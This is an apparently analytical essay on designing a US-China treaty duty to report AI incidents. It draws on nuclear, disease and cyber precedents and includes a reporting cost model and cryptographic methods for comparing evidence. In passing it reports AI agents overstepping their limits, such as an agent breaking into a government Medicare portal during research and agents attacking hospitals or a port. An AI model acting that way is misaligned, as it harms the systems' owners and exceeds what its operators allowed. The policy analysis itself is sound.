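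Due diligence also depends on a wrongful act or a violation of another state's rights. It is unclear whether copying a few unpublished files from a foreign statistics portal meets this condition, because states disagree about when an intrusion violates sovereignty. A treaty could remove this uncertainty by requiring notice of a defined event, whether or not it was unlawful.

### Evidence for an accusation

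The UN Group of Governmental Experts also addressed false accusations. It noted in its report that evidence that an attack came from a state's territory or computers may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* reads this as a point about public accusations. The UN report does not specify how much evidence a government needs, or whether it must show it to the accused state, its allies or the public.

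American officials have read such language narrowly. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in a 2016 speech that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before responding to a cyberattack. In his view, a state must act reasonably on the facts it has but does not need absolute certainty, and publishing evidence is a policy choice that may help persuade others. Intelligence agencies have good reason to favour this position, since disclosure could reveal how they watch an attacker.

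China puts much more weight on disclosed proof. When the United States and its allies blamed it for the hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that such findings need sufficient evidence and that linking an attack to a government needs particular care. China responded similarly to Anthropic's accusation in 2025 and to the distillation advisory in 2026. This standard protects innocent states from guesswork, but it also lets a guilty state avoid blame when its accuser cannot publish its sources.

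China's concern has some legal basis. An accusation can lead to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may use to make the responsible state comply with the law. A state that takes them against the wrong government may itself be acting unlawfully. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China also blocked references to the law of war in the UN group's 2012–2013 talks, arguing that they would legitimise armed conflict in cyberspace.

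The disagreement is easier to manage if a government separates a warning from an accusation. Washington could tell Beijing that an agent that seems to use a Chinese model is attacking American hospitals, and ask for help identifying it, without alleging that the Chinese state is responsible. Bessent's public claim about the French refrigerators could be taken as a warning or an accusation. Under the 2015 language, a government that accuses another state should support the charge with evidence, though on Egan's view Bessent had no legal duty to publish any.

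### Whether a notice concedes fault

Article 11 gives considerable protection to a government that fears its notice will look like a confession. The International Law Commission says that a state does not become responsible for private conduct merely by acknowledging it or even approving of it. The state must clearly adopt the conduct as its own. So if Washington reported that an American company's agent had entered a Chinese hospital's network, the report alone would not make the break-in an American act. A statement that the United States accepted responsibility might, even if officials had tried to prevent the break-in and deeply regretted it.

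Governments are used to choosing such words carefully. In 1999, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims of its bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but called the payment voluntary and denied that it acknowledged legal liability. Two years later, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the US ambassador wrote that his government was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death. Chinese officials presented the letter as an apology, but American officials denied it was one. The articles on state responsibility also let states agree on special rules between themselves, so a treaty could settle the question with a no-fault clause.

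A notice can still be evidence of what a government knew. Suppose an American company's agent inside a Chinese water utility shuts down the pumps on 1 September, and on 10 September Washington tells Beijing that it had known about the agent since 12 August. The notice would not make the shutdown an American act, but it would prove that officials knew of the danger 20 days beforehand. China could then argue, as Britain did against Albania, that the United States should have warned it in time. A clause saying that the notice admits no fault would not answer that argument, which is about the delay.

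## How doubt about the cause weakens the duty

A late notice can prove that a government knew of a danger and kept quiet, so a government that has already waited has a reason to go on waiting. Doubt about the cause gives it an excuse. Under a duty to report incidents involving a state's own models, the argument that doubt permits silence has four premises:

1. A notification duty binds a state only once its trigger has occurred.
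2. If the trigger is an incident involving the state's own model, it has occurred only when the state knows that the model is its own.
3. States gain that knowledge slowly and seldom with certainty.
4. The other government cannot prove that the state knew sooner.

If all four are true, a state can stay silent for months without clearly breaching its duty.

### The four premises

A state may have other obligations even before its duty to notify is triggered. International law requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, and a government that told its officials not to ask whose model was involved could hardly claim to be doing so. Under the Corfu Channel judgment, it also cannot simply plead ignorance when another state asks about an incident. These obligations help only if another government suspects enough to ask, or can show that officials avoided finding out.

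Whether the state must know that the model is its own depends on the treaty's wording. A duty to report "incidents involving its models" could apply whether or not the state knows. On that reading, if Australia had such a treaty with the United States, Washington would have owed it notice of the Medicare break-in as early as June, when nobody at OpenAI knew about the incident. A court would probably read a knowledge requirement into the phrase, because it would be reluctant to blame a government for not reporting something it had no way of knowing.

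The second premise is the easiest for negotiators to remove, because they could leave ownership out of the duty altogether. In September, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) described the American proposal as covering AI incidents that could threaten national security, which could include an attack by anybody's model. Under that description, a government could owe notice without knowing whose model was responsible. Bessent's speech in November referred instead to each country's own models.

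The delays of 2026 support the claim that knowledge comes slowly, but OpenAI and Hugging Face found the match within a day of comparing their evidence. A government that waits for certainty before contacting the other side may be withholding evidence that both sides need to become certain.

Governments also depend on companies for that evidence. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in the United States and China do not provide the information a notice would need. The White House accord that six companies signed in September does not require them to report incidents to regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report AI incidents, but it is not a regulator and cannot enforce its recommendations. The US government's main AI testing centre has an annual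 budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

China has fewer political obstacles to regulation, and its cyberspace regulator recently required companies to make their models traceable. But Lee and Hedlin note that several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI, and that China has no central body specialising in AI safety. One agency might know about an incident while the agency responsible for the channel does not.

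The other government may sometimes be able to prove that a government knew about an incident earlier than it admitted. Employees talk to reporters, as they did about the German wiki, and legislators open investigations. Intelligence agencies may intercept officials discussing the incident. The risk of exposure is probably greater for the United States than for China, where the press and legislature are less likely to reveal a government's silence. The same treaty could therefore put more pressure on the United States than on China.

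### When reporting pays

A simple model can show how doubt and the risk of exposure work together. It is only illustrative, and all of its numbers are invented. Suppose a government has learned of a serious incident and is deciding whether to report it. Let:

- p be the chance that the model is its own
- q be the chance that somebody exposes its silence, if the model is its own
- S be the cost of that exposure
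- E be the harm if the other side takes the event for an attack
- R be the cost of reporting, such as embarrassment or revealing a weakness

Reporting pays when:

p(qS + E) > R

The left side is the expected cost of silence. Dividing both sides by qS + E gives the reporting threshold, the value p must exceed for reporting to have the lower expected cost. The table sets R at 1 and S at 10, so exposure costs ten times as much as reporting.

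| Chance of exposure (q) | Harm from misreading (E) | Report once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1, so never |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 |

With an even chance of exposure, a government should report an incident even when the model is probably not its own. If that chance falls to one in ten, reporting is never worthwhile, even for a government certain that the model is its own. If there is also a serious risk that the other side will take the incident for an attack, the threshold for reporting returns to a 0.2 probability that the model is the government's own. A government that considers only these consequences would therefore be more willing to report an agent in a power grid than one in a statistics portal.

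Better evidence can raise the probability of an attribution enough to justify a report. In the earlier example of a test run on 500 candidate models, a single match had a 16% chance of being right, which would be too low to justify a report in the first row of the table. A second, independent match raised the chance to about 95%, which would be more than enough.

The government's own doubt about the cause lowers p, and other people's doubt lowers q, because they can't expose a government for hiding an incident unless they can link the incident to its model. Better forensic methods could therefore make silence less attractive even if the government's own investigators never used them.

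The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Time.** A government can wait and decide later, but the risk of exposure builds up. If the chance is 10% each month and the months are independent, it reaches about 72% after a year.
- **Choosing not to know.** The model treats p as given, but a government can raise or lower it by investigating. If it expects bad news, it may prefer not to look.
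- **Suspicion of an innocent state.** The formula counts E only when the model is the government's own. The other side may also see an attack when the model belongs to somebody else, in which case even a government that is sure of its innocence has a reason to call.
- **Future dealings.** A government that reports may receive more warnings in return, or may find that the other side uses its notices against it.
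- **Different interests.** A company may bear most of the cost of reporting while the government bears the risk of a crisis. The victims' losses do not appear in the formula at all.

The model also assumes that officials know the numbers, when in practice they would be guessing at all of them.

### Chernobyl

Moscow's silence after the Chernobyl accident did not depend on doubt about the cause. The reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The authorities began evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon but made no public announcement.

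According to Kyiv Post, the first alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station came just before 7 a.m. on Monday 28 April. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that monitors at the gate had detected radioactivity on employees who had walked across open ground. Instruments showed nothing abnormal in the reactor buildings or the chimneys, but the plant declared an alert and evacuated everyone it did not immediately need. The institute heard about it at around 10 a.m.

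Shortly after 10.30, the Studsvik research centre, about 200 kilometres down the coast, also reported abnormal readings. Its managers thought the radioactivity came from one of their own laboratories, according to WISE's *Accident and immediate consequences*.

The Swedish defence research institute had a network of air-sampling stations designed to detect nuclear tests. When the institute heard about Forsmark at 12.15, its scientists immediately analysed the latest filter from Stockholm. The proportions of different radioactive substances showed that a reactor accident had happened somewhere. Wind records showed that the air had come from the direction of Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. That excluded every Swedish reactor and left five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. The scientists reported this at around 1 p.m., about 45 minutes after the institute heard about Forsmark.

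They had strong evidence. Around the town of Gävle, outdoor radiation initially rose to about 100 times its earlier level. As with the Medicare breach, the evidence existed before anybody looked at it. Some of Sweden's permanent monitoring stations had recorded an increase on 27 April, but the authorities began collecting the readings systematically only after the alarm at Forsmark.

Scandinavian officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and Time reported that the Soviets denied for six hours that anything had happened. RFE/RL adds that Soviet nuclear officials said they knew of no incident. Some of them may have been telling the truth, since others in the government could have known about it without telling them.

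At 9 p.m., a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement. In the translation carried by UPI (1986), it said that there had been an accident at Chernobyl "as one of the atomic reactors was damaged", that measures were under way, that those affected were receiving aid and that the government had set up a commission. It gave no date, cause or radiation level, and did not mention other countries.

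In the model, p was 1 and q was close to 1, because the wind was carrying the evidence abroad. With S at 10 and R at 1, reporting would clearly have been the better choice. Soviet leaders may have underestimated the chance of exposure, or they may have thought that admitting the accident would be far more damaging than the invented numbers imply. A clearer trigger would not have helped much if they were willing to hide an accident they knew about. Sweden's evidence helped because it made denial difficult within a day.

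Moscow did not clearly breach a duty to notify Sweden of the Chernobyl explosion, because the 1971 agreement did not apply and the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents came five months later.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

Three decades later, denial worked much better. Ruthenium-106 is a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission that monitoring stations do not normally find in the air. On 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Italy told an informal network of European scientists that it had detected the substance in Milan. Reports from the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway followed the same day. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, give the highest reading as 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), at Zimnicea in Romania on 30 September. Even this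 reading posed no threat to health.

On 7 October, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked 43 states for their measurements and for any known source. According to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*, it wanted the measurements partly so that it could recommend protective measures if necessary. The official statements over the following months were:

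| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2017 | Authorities in Russia's Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk regions rule out a release there. |
| 21 November | Russia's weather service says it measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September. Mayak, a nuclear complex in the region, denies being the source. |
| 23 November | The IAEA holds a press conference on the release. The states it asked have all sent data, but none has declared an accident or a known source. |
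| 8 December | Russian officials again exclude Mayak, saying that there are no traces in the soil around it. They suggest that a satellite's radioactive battery burned up in the atmosphere. |
| 11 April 2018 | A commission set up by a Russian institute, with foreign experts, concludes that there is not enough data to verify any explanation. |

Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, said there were no incidents at any of its sites in September or October. A Russian inspector who visited Mayak in November told the commission that he saw no anomalies from the previous month.

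Masson and colleagues used data from about 330 sampling locations to test the competing explanations. An accident in a working reactor would have released many other radioactive substances, but laboratories found none in unusual amounts. A satellite would have left more ruthenium at high altitude, but mountain stations found less than stations lower down, and space organisations reported no missing satellite. The filters also contained traces of ruthenium-103, which loses half its radioactivity every 39 days and so would not be expected in a satellite's battery.

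Romania's high readings made it an obvious suspect. But many Romanian stations detected the cloud at the same time, so it must already have been about 600 kilometres wide when it arrived. The cloud also moved from east to west. When the researchers adjusted for how long each station had sampled the air, Romania no longer had the highest levels.

The researchers traced the winds back from Zimnicea and found that the air had passed close to Mayak on 25 or 26 September. They estimated a release of 250 trillion becquerels, compared with about half a trillion in a 1993 explosion at another Russian reprocessing plant. They thought the release came from a reprocessing facility in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak, but their evidence was stronger for the region than for the plant. A French organisation had tested eight soil samples taken around Mayak, none from closer than about 16 kilometres, and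 only one contained ruthenium-106. The researchers also warned that high readings near a nuclear site may partly reflect the number of people taking measurements there.

In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) compared the non-radioactive forms of ruthenium in a Vienna filter from the time of the cloud with those in four filters from other dates. The Vienna sample matched spent fuel from a Russian-designed type of civilian power reactor, mixed with natural ruthenium. Many countries operate reactors of that type, but very few have a plant that reprocesses fuel, and Mayak routinely handles fuel from one version of the reactor. They concluded that Mayak was the most likely source.

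Together, the wind and fuel evidence make a strong case because they depend on different measurements, so an error in one would probably not affect the other. But by 2020 no country had accepted responsibility, and outsiders still could not establish what the Russian government knew. A plant might have concealed an accident from its regulator, or officials might have known and denied it.

The argument from doubt explains this case better than it explains Chernobyl. Russia could point to unanswered questions about the source, and nobody could force it to open Mayak's records. It also risked little by staying silent, because the cloud harmed nobody outside Russia and there was no sign that any government took it for an attack. If q is 0.5 and R is 1, but the loss from exposure is only 1 and E is 0, the model implies that even a government certain of its guilt does better by keeping quiet.

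Investigators of an AI incident would usually have less evidence than those who traced the ruthenium. Air filters in dozens of countries collected the ruthenium whether or not Russia cooperated, and only a few plants could have released it. Most records of an AI agent belong to its operator or developer, but the victim can at least preserve its own logs for later analysis. Hopp and colleagues could test the Vienna filter long after the cloud had gone only because someone had kept it.

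### Mistaken admissions and accusations

A rule that encourages early reports will also produce false ones. On the morning of 28 April, staff at Forsmark and Studsvik wrongly suspected their own sites. If Sweden had been required to notify its neighbours of Swedish nuclear accidents, it might reasonably have sent a notice at 11 a.m. and withdrawn it two hours later. The mistake would have done little harm, because Sweden would have corrected it quickly and its neighbours were already checking their own instruments.

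A false attribution in an AI case could take weeks to correct. An American developer might run a test on a Chinese hospital's logs, get a match and tell Washington, which then reports to Beijing that an American model caused the attack. If the match is false, Chinese investigators may stop looking for the model responsible, and the developer may lose customers over an attack its model did not cause. When Washington withdraws the notice, Beijing may suspect that the original was true.

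The model can include this risk. Let M be the cost of wrongly admitting that the model is one's own. Reporting then pays when:

p(qS + E) > R + (1 − p)M

In the first row of the table, where q is 0.5 and E is 0, an M of 2 raises the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.43. A government that saw a one-in-three chance that the model was its own would then stay silent. Stating its degree of confidence would reduce M, because a government that reported only a possible match would have less to retract.

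A mistaken accusation can make matters worse, because the accused government may retaliate or stop cooperating. After the 2017 release of radioactive ruthenium, Romania came under suspicion as the source, although it had only recorded the highest uncorrected level. Hopp and colleagues link the idea of a Romanian release to Rosatom's statement. In an AI incident, investigators could similarly blame the country that hosts the server with the clearest traces, when the operator had only rented that server.

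An accused state also has trouble proving its innocence. Romania could show that the cloud had come from the east, but a government that denies owning an unidentified AI agent may have to offer access to its companies' models and records. It will be reluctant to do so, and its denial will then sound much like a guilty government's.

Sweeping accusations can discourage the reports that a channel needs. Frudd reports that Bessent, in the interview where he attributed all AI-based attacks to Chinese models, also argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Chinese officials who expect Washington to use a notice as an argument for competing harder have a larger R, so they are less likely to send one.

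### Reluctance to reveal how one knows

Governments can detect an incident and still be unwilling to present their evidence. The ruthenium researchers were able to publish theirs. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* reports more than 1,300 readings and about 70 contributing experts. The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests had also detected the cloud, but researchers must sign a confidentiality agreement to see its data, so Masson and colleagues included only the parts that others had already published.

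Evidence about an AI agent is often more sensitive than an air sample. Intelligence agencies want to protect their sources, developers want to protect the secret questions they use to identify their models, and the victim may not want a rival government to learn which weakness the agent used. Each might prefer to stay silent, even when the state that owes notice has not given it.

In the model, q therefore depends on whether another government would reveal an incident as well as whether it would detect it. If there is a 50% chance that it detects the incident, but only a 20% chance that it would then reveal what it knows, the chance of exposure is 10%. With S at 10 and E at 0, that reduction means a government that should otherwise report at p = 0.2 should never report. The detecting government could increase q by promising to raise incidents privately over the channel, where it might need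 to show only a timestamp or a short extract from the victim's logs. Private exposure would deter silence less than a public accusation would, but it might happen more often.

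## Duties that do not wait for attribution

Negotiators can give governments much less excuse to delay notification by tying the duty to something they can observe early, such as damage, rather than to the identity of the model. Existing arrangements for nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and cyber incidents do this to different degrees, and the record of each shows where it fails.

### Nuclear accidents

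The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) opened for signature five months after Chernobyl and entered into force a month later. It applies when an accident at a reactor or other listed nuclear facility sends, or may send, radioactive material across a border in a way that could matter for another state's safety. The facility must belong to the notifying state or to people or companies under its "jurisdiction or control". A government therefore has to know that an accident is its own before it owes notice, but not why it happened.

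Article 2 requires the state to notify "forthwith" the countries that the accident may affect, giving its nature, time and location. Under Article 5, the state must then provide more detail, but only data "as then available", and the cause it reports may be "assumed or established". It must add to this information at intervals, so an official who can only guess at the cause can report that guess and correct it later.

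The drafters could assume that a government knew which reactors were its own, as could be assumed of warheads in 1971. The phrase "jurisdiction or control" does suit AI in one respect, because it covers private companies as well as government bodies.

The ruthenium cloud of 2017 exposed weaknesses in the convention. Russia is a party, and if the release came from Mayak, it clearly crossed borders. But the duty covers only releases that could be "of radiological safety significance" for another state, and the cloud posed no threat to health. Russia could have admitted the release and still argued that it had no duty to notify anyone. Article 3 lets states report other accidents voluntarily, and all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have said they would report accidents involving nuclear weapons on that basis.

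The other weakness is in Article 6, which requires a state to respond promptly to an affected country's questions. The duty binds only a state already "providing information" under Article 2, so a government that denies having had an accident has no duty under Article 6 to answer. The article also sets no deadline.

### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations depend much less on knowing the source. The World Health Organization's member states adopted the present version in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and it binds almost every country. Earlier versions covered only a short list of named diseases, so they did not apply to new ones.

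Article 6 of the regulations requires a government to notify the WHO of an outbreak within 24 hours of assessing that it meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so it cannot put off notification indefinitely by continuing to study the outbreak. Article 7 requires a government to share information about unusual events "irrespective of origin or source".

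Under Article 10, when the WHO hears from the press, doctors or anyone else about an outbreak that a government has not reported, it asks that government to verify the information. The government has 24 hours to give an initial reply or acknowledge the request. If the government refuses the WHO's offer to work together on assessing the outbreak, the WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk justifies it.

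The system worked well in April 2009, when American laboratories found a new influenza virus in two Californian children who had no known contact with pigs. The United States notified the WHO on 18 April, the day after confirming the second case, without knowing where the virus came from. The system worked less well at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the WHO's own timeline, its China office found a statement about pneumonia cases on a Wuhan health authority's website on 31 December 2019. The WHO asked Beijing for information the next day and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. The regulations set no penalty for a late reply.

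Governments that report promptly can also suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A similar problem would arise under an AI agreement if each notice led to new export controls.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that the Washington–Moscow hotline is the wrong template for most AI risk, partly because models spread so widely. He notes that between February and September 2026, Chinese models went from a small minority to a majority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. When a model is used this widely, as with a virus, knowing its country of origin helps little in predicting where it will next cause trouble. The comparison is weaker for deliberate attacks, because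 an operator can choose a target, plant false evidence and stop when investigators approach. AI also has no equivalent of the WHO to collect reports from third parties and demand an answer, so under a bilateral agreement each government would have to question the other directly.

### Cyber incidents

In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed that their governments could use the link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to ask each other about cyber incidents that threatened national security. The arrangement mainly lets a government that has found an intrusion ask the other about it without first proving who was responsible. It does not oblige either side to report an intrusion.

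Neither government has used the cyber link much. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite figures from the American centre's director showing that the centre handled 26 cyber notifications from 2017 to 2022, including those exchanged with partners in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), compared with almost 12,900 under the New START nuclear treaty. New START required notices of routine events such as the movement of missiles, while the cyber arrangement let each government decide when to write, and governments seldom did. According to press reports, the Obama administration used the link in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American presidential election, but it had already accused Russia in public.

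The American centre sent its notice about SolarWinds to the OSCE partners, not over the bilateral link. Intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to the American company's network management software, and thousands of customers had installed the update. Gottemoeller and Zhukov date the notice to the autumn of 2020, months before Washington formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021. American officials may already have suspected Russia when the notice went out. Russia belongs to the OSCE, so if the notice went to every member, Russia received it too.

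The centres can work quickly because the two sides agree on the format of each notice in advance. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe these notices as in effect pre-authorised, so officers can send them without asking their superiors each time. They doubt that Beijing would easily accept this, because it is used to supervising such communications closely. But China has some experience of routine notices through its agreement with Russia on announcing missile launches.

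### Proposals for the AI channel

On 20 November 2026, President Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Nobody outside the governments can therefore say whether they will include a notification duty.

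VOA reports that Kyle Chan expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggests a much broader category, unauthorised access by an AI agent to websites in either country. Melanie Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* also includes the theft of weights by non-state actors, if the weights then spread uncontrollably.

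These suggestions barely address what happens when the cause is unknown. Most of the wording for such cases has to come by analogy from older agreements.

| Provision | Closest precedent | Proposals for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on the event | International Health Regulations | Triolo, Chan, Sisson and Logogram suggest events to cover; the wording below is by analogy |
| Staged notices with stated confidence | Article 5 of the 1986 convention | Arnold and Llerena propose a short early notice under domestic law; the confidence levels are by analogy |
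| No admission of fault | The European Commission's statement on company reports | By analogy |
| Right to ask, with a deadline | Article 10 of the International Health Regulations; US–Russian cyber inquiries | By analogy |
| Comparing evidence confidentially | Testing of chemical weapons samples by independent laboratories | Finlayson and colleagues propose a trusted third party for one kind of signature; the rest is by analogy |

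### A trigger that depends on the event

A clause that left the model's identity out of the trigger could read:

> Each Party shall notify the other within six hours after any of its authorities learns of a serious event that has affected or may affect the other Party, if an AI system appears to have taken part. This duty applies whether or not the Party knows which model took part, who was operating it or from where.

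The phrase "any of its authorities" would prevent a repeat of the Australian case, in which a message about the Medicare breach spent more than a week inside an agency before it reached ministers. The clause would work only alongside the domestic reporting rules that Triolo recommends. Those rules should cover cloud companies as well as AI developers and apply before anyone has identified the cause.

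Even these duties require some attribution, because officials must decide whether an AI system "appears" to have taken part. That word deliberately sets a low standard. In the French refrigerator attacks, the public evidence of AI involvement was so thin that officials could reasonably have disagreed about whether the clause applied. A government that was unsure could still report the event and state its uncertainty.

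The obvious objection is that such a broad duty would bury both governments in notices, given how many incidents OpenAI's agents alone caused in 2026. The health regulations' four questions suggest a way to define "serious". A government would have to notify if it answered yes to at least two of these:

- Has the event caused serious harm, or could it soon do so?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread to other systems or countries?
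- Might the other government take it for an attack?

Suppose the Medicare portal had belonged to the Chinese government. Australian officials rated the breach's impact as low, so the answer to the harm question would probably be no. But it was unusual for a model to break into a government system while doing research, and a government could easily mistake that for espionage, so the United States would have to notify. The German wiki incident was also unusual, but it harmed few people and hardly looked like an attack, so OpenAI could have described it in a periodic report instead.

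Governments can handle a large volume of notices if the form is simple. New START notices averaged about six a day, but they concerned missiles, and an officer could fill in the fields without making a difficult judgement. An AI notice would need the technical staff that Triolo suggests. Yang reports that in September the channel amounted to an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and two senior politicians cannot meet a six-hour deadline alone. The 1986 convention requires contact points that are available at all times, and an AI agreement could copy that article almost word for word.

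### Notices in stages

The 1986 convention leaves the timing of later notices to the state. Fixed deadlines would make it easier to notice when one was missing:

> The notifying Party shall report what it then knows, and shall send further notices within 48 hours and 14 days. It shall state separately how confident it is in its identification of the model, the operator and any link to a state. It shall withdraw any earlier finding that it no longer believes, and give the reason.

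Numbers would be safer than words for stating confidence. "Likely" can mean 55% to one reader and 85% to another, and translation into Chinese makes misunderstanding more likely. But investigators can calculate a probability only for some findings, such as a match from a test with known error rates. For others, such as whether a suspect is telling the truth, the number would be an official's judgement, and the notice should describe it as one.

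A detailed notice could also help attackers. If Washington explained how an agent broke into a Chinese hospital, Chinese hackers could try the same method on American hospitals that use the same software. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report weaknesses in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, so telling a Chinese software supplier may amount to telling the government. The treaty could let the sender leave out the method of entry, as long as it gave the victim enough information to stop the attack and repaired its own systems promptly. The victim would then learn which machine to disconnect before learning why the attack worked. This would sometimes slow the repair, and for a hospital in the middle of an attack, the full explanation should come first.

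### Protection for governments that report

A clause on fault could read:

> A notice is not an admission of fault by the notifying Party or by any person or company under its jurisdiction. Neither Party shall impose sanctions or trade restrictions on the other because of a notice sent on time.

The second sentence responds to South Africa's experience. It would be hard to enforce, since a government could impose the same restrictions and give a different reason. It also wouldn't stop a minister from quoting a Chinese notice in a speech about the dangers of Chinese models. The treaty could reduce that risk by keeping notices confidential unless both sides agreed to publish them, but then the public and the victims might not hear about an incident for months. Companies' duties to inform victims should therefore continue to apply.

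Late notices are harder to handle. If the clause protected them fully, a government could wait until exposure was certain and then claim protection. If it gave them none, a government that had missed the deadline would have even more reason to hide the incident. A compromise would not treat the content of a late notice as an admission of fault, but would let the other government complain about the delay. This would keep the risk of reporting low while still penalizing delay.

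### The right to ask

The 1971 agreement allowed either side to request information but did not require an answer. A stronger clause could read:

> Either Party may send the other evidence of an event and ask whether it recognises the model or the operator. The other Party shall acknowledge the question within 24 hours and answer it within 72 hours. It may answer "yes", "no" or "unable to tell", and shall say which records it has searched.

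The 24-hour deadline comes from the health regulations. The longer deadline gives companies time to search their records. "Unable to tell" must be an acceptable answer, or a government with poor records will have to guess. A government that gives this answer should also have to say whether it asked its companies, because otherwise the answer could mean that nobody looked.

Such a question could also help with LaRoche's problem of how a government would show that nobody had ordered an attack. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also raise this problem in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026).

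Either government could use the questions to gather intelligence. Washington could send Beijing extracts from an agent's answers, pretend that they came from an attack, and learn from the reply how well China can recognise models. If the model was a secret prototype, a truthful yes would reveal that it exists. The party asking should therefore have to supply evidence from the event, such as the victim's logs, with enough detail for the other side to check that something happened. The reply could confirm that a system under the replying party's jurisdiction was involved without naming the model, which would normally be enough to calm a crisis. A yearly limit on questions would also help, but it should not apply while an attack is under way, because a government could already have used up its allowance.

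False answers are harder to prevent. A government that ordered an attack will answer no, or will answer yes and blame an agent that acted on its own. No wording can stop this, but the requirement to list the records searched makes a lie more specific, and so easier for a whistleblower or a later investigation to contradict. A government that claims an agent acted alone could also be required to preserve the agent's instructions and logs for a fixed period, say two years. If it then refused to let anyone examine them, the other side would have good reason to doubt the claim.

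### Comparing evidence without handing it over

An answer is more convincing if both sides can check it, but an American developer will not give Beijing its weights or secret test questions, and a Chinese power company will not send Washington a full record of its network. Triolo expects the channel to last only if it protects sensitive information.

Suppose both sides hold lists of technical clues, such as server names, account names and stolen passwords. They can find the clues that appear on both lists without showing each other the rest. Cryptographers call this private set intersection, and one standard version works as follows:

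1. Both sides use the same public formula to turn each clue x into a number, h(x).
2. Washington raises each of its numbers to a secret power a, and Beijing raises each of its own to a secret power b. They exchange the results.
3. Each side raises the numbers it received to its own secret power.
4. Both lists now contain numbers of the form h(x)^(ab), and the sides compare them.

The order of the powers does not matter, so the same clue produces the same final number on both lists. Different clues produce different numbers, apart from a negligible chance of coincidence. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes it impractical for either side to work out the other's secret power or clues.

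The secret powers matter because some clues are easy to guess. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and if the two sides exchanged simple codes for them, a computer could try every address in minutes. Even with the full method, Beijing could add addresses it was curious about and learn which ones Washington was also investigating, so the treaty would have to limit the length of the lists. The method could have worked in the Hugging Face case, because the company had found the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI presumably had a list of its own servers.

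For planted fingerprints, a developer could write each secret question and answer in a separate file before any incident, add a long random number, and deposit a cryptographic hash of the file with both governments. A hash is a short code that anyone can recalculate from the file but that does not reveal its contents. After an incident, the developer would put one question to the suspect agent in front of observers, then reveal only that question's file. The observers could check the file against its hash, which would prove that the developer had not invented the question after seeing the agent's answers. This works only if somebody still has the agent or its weights.

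For tests that need the model weights, the two governments could use a laboratory they both trust in a third country. The developer would bring its model on its own computer, and the other side would bring the suspect copy. The laboratory would run an agreed comparison with no network connection and release only the result. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons uses independent laboratories for a similar reason, and sends them control samples with the real ones so that the laboratories cannot tell which is which.

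Control samples could also expose a developer that lies about recognising its own open-weight model. The laboratory would run the published model on its own computers to produce nine transcripts, mix them with the incident's transcript and ten from other models, and remove anything that identified the victim. To deny only the incident's transcript, the developer would have to pick it out from the ten its model produced, and a random guess would be right 10% of the time. If the developer denied all ten, the laboratory would know that nine of the denials were wrong. This would not work for a rented model, because the developer could search its records and see which transcripts came from the laboratory. It would also fail if the attacker had altered the model enough to make its answers stand out.

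A government that distrusts every third country could still use the cryptographic comparison. A matching server name would often settle more than a test of the model.

### One incident in three notices

In this invented case, the United States and China have a treaty with the clauses above. An AI agent cancels the berth bookings at a container port in eastern China, and ships cannot unload. The agent's traffic comes from a server in Ohio. An American cloud company notices it and tells the US government, which starts the government's six-hour period. Four hours later, Beijing sends the server's address over the channel and asks, "Is this yours?"

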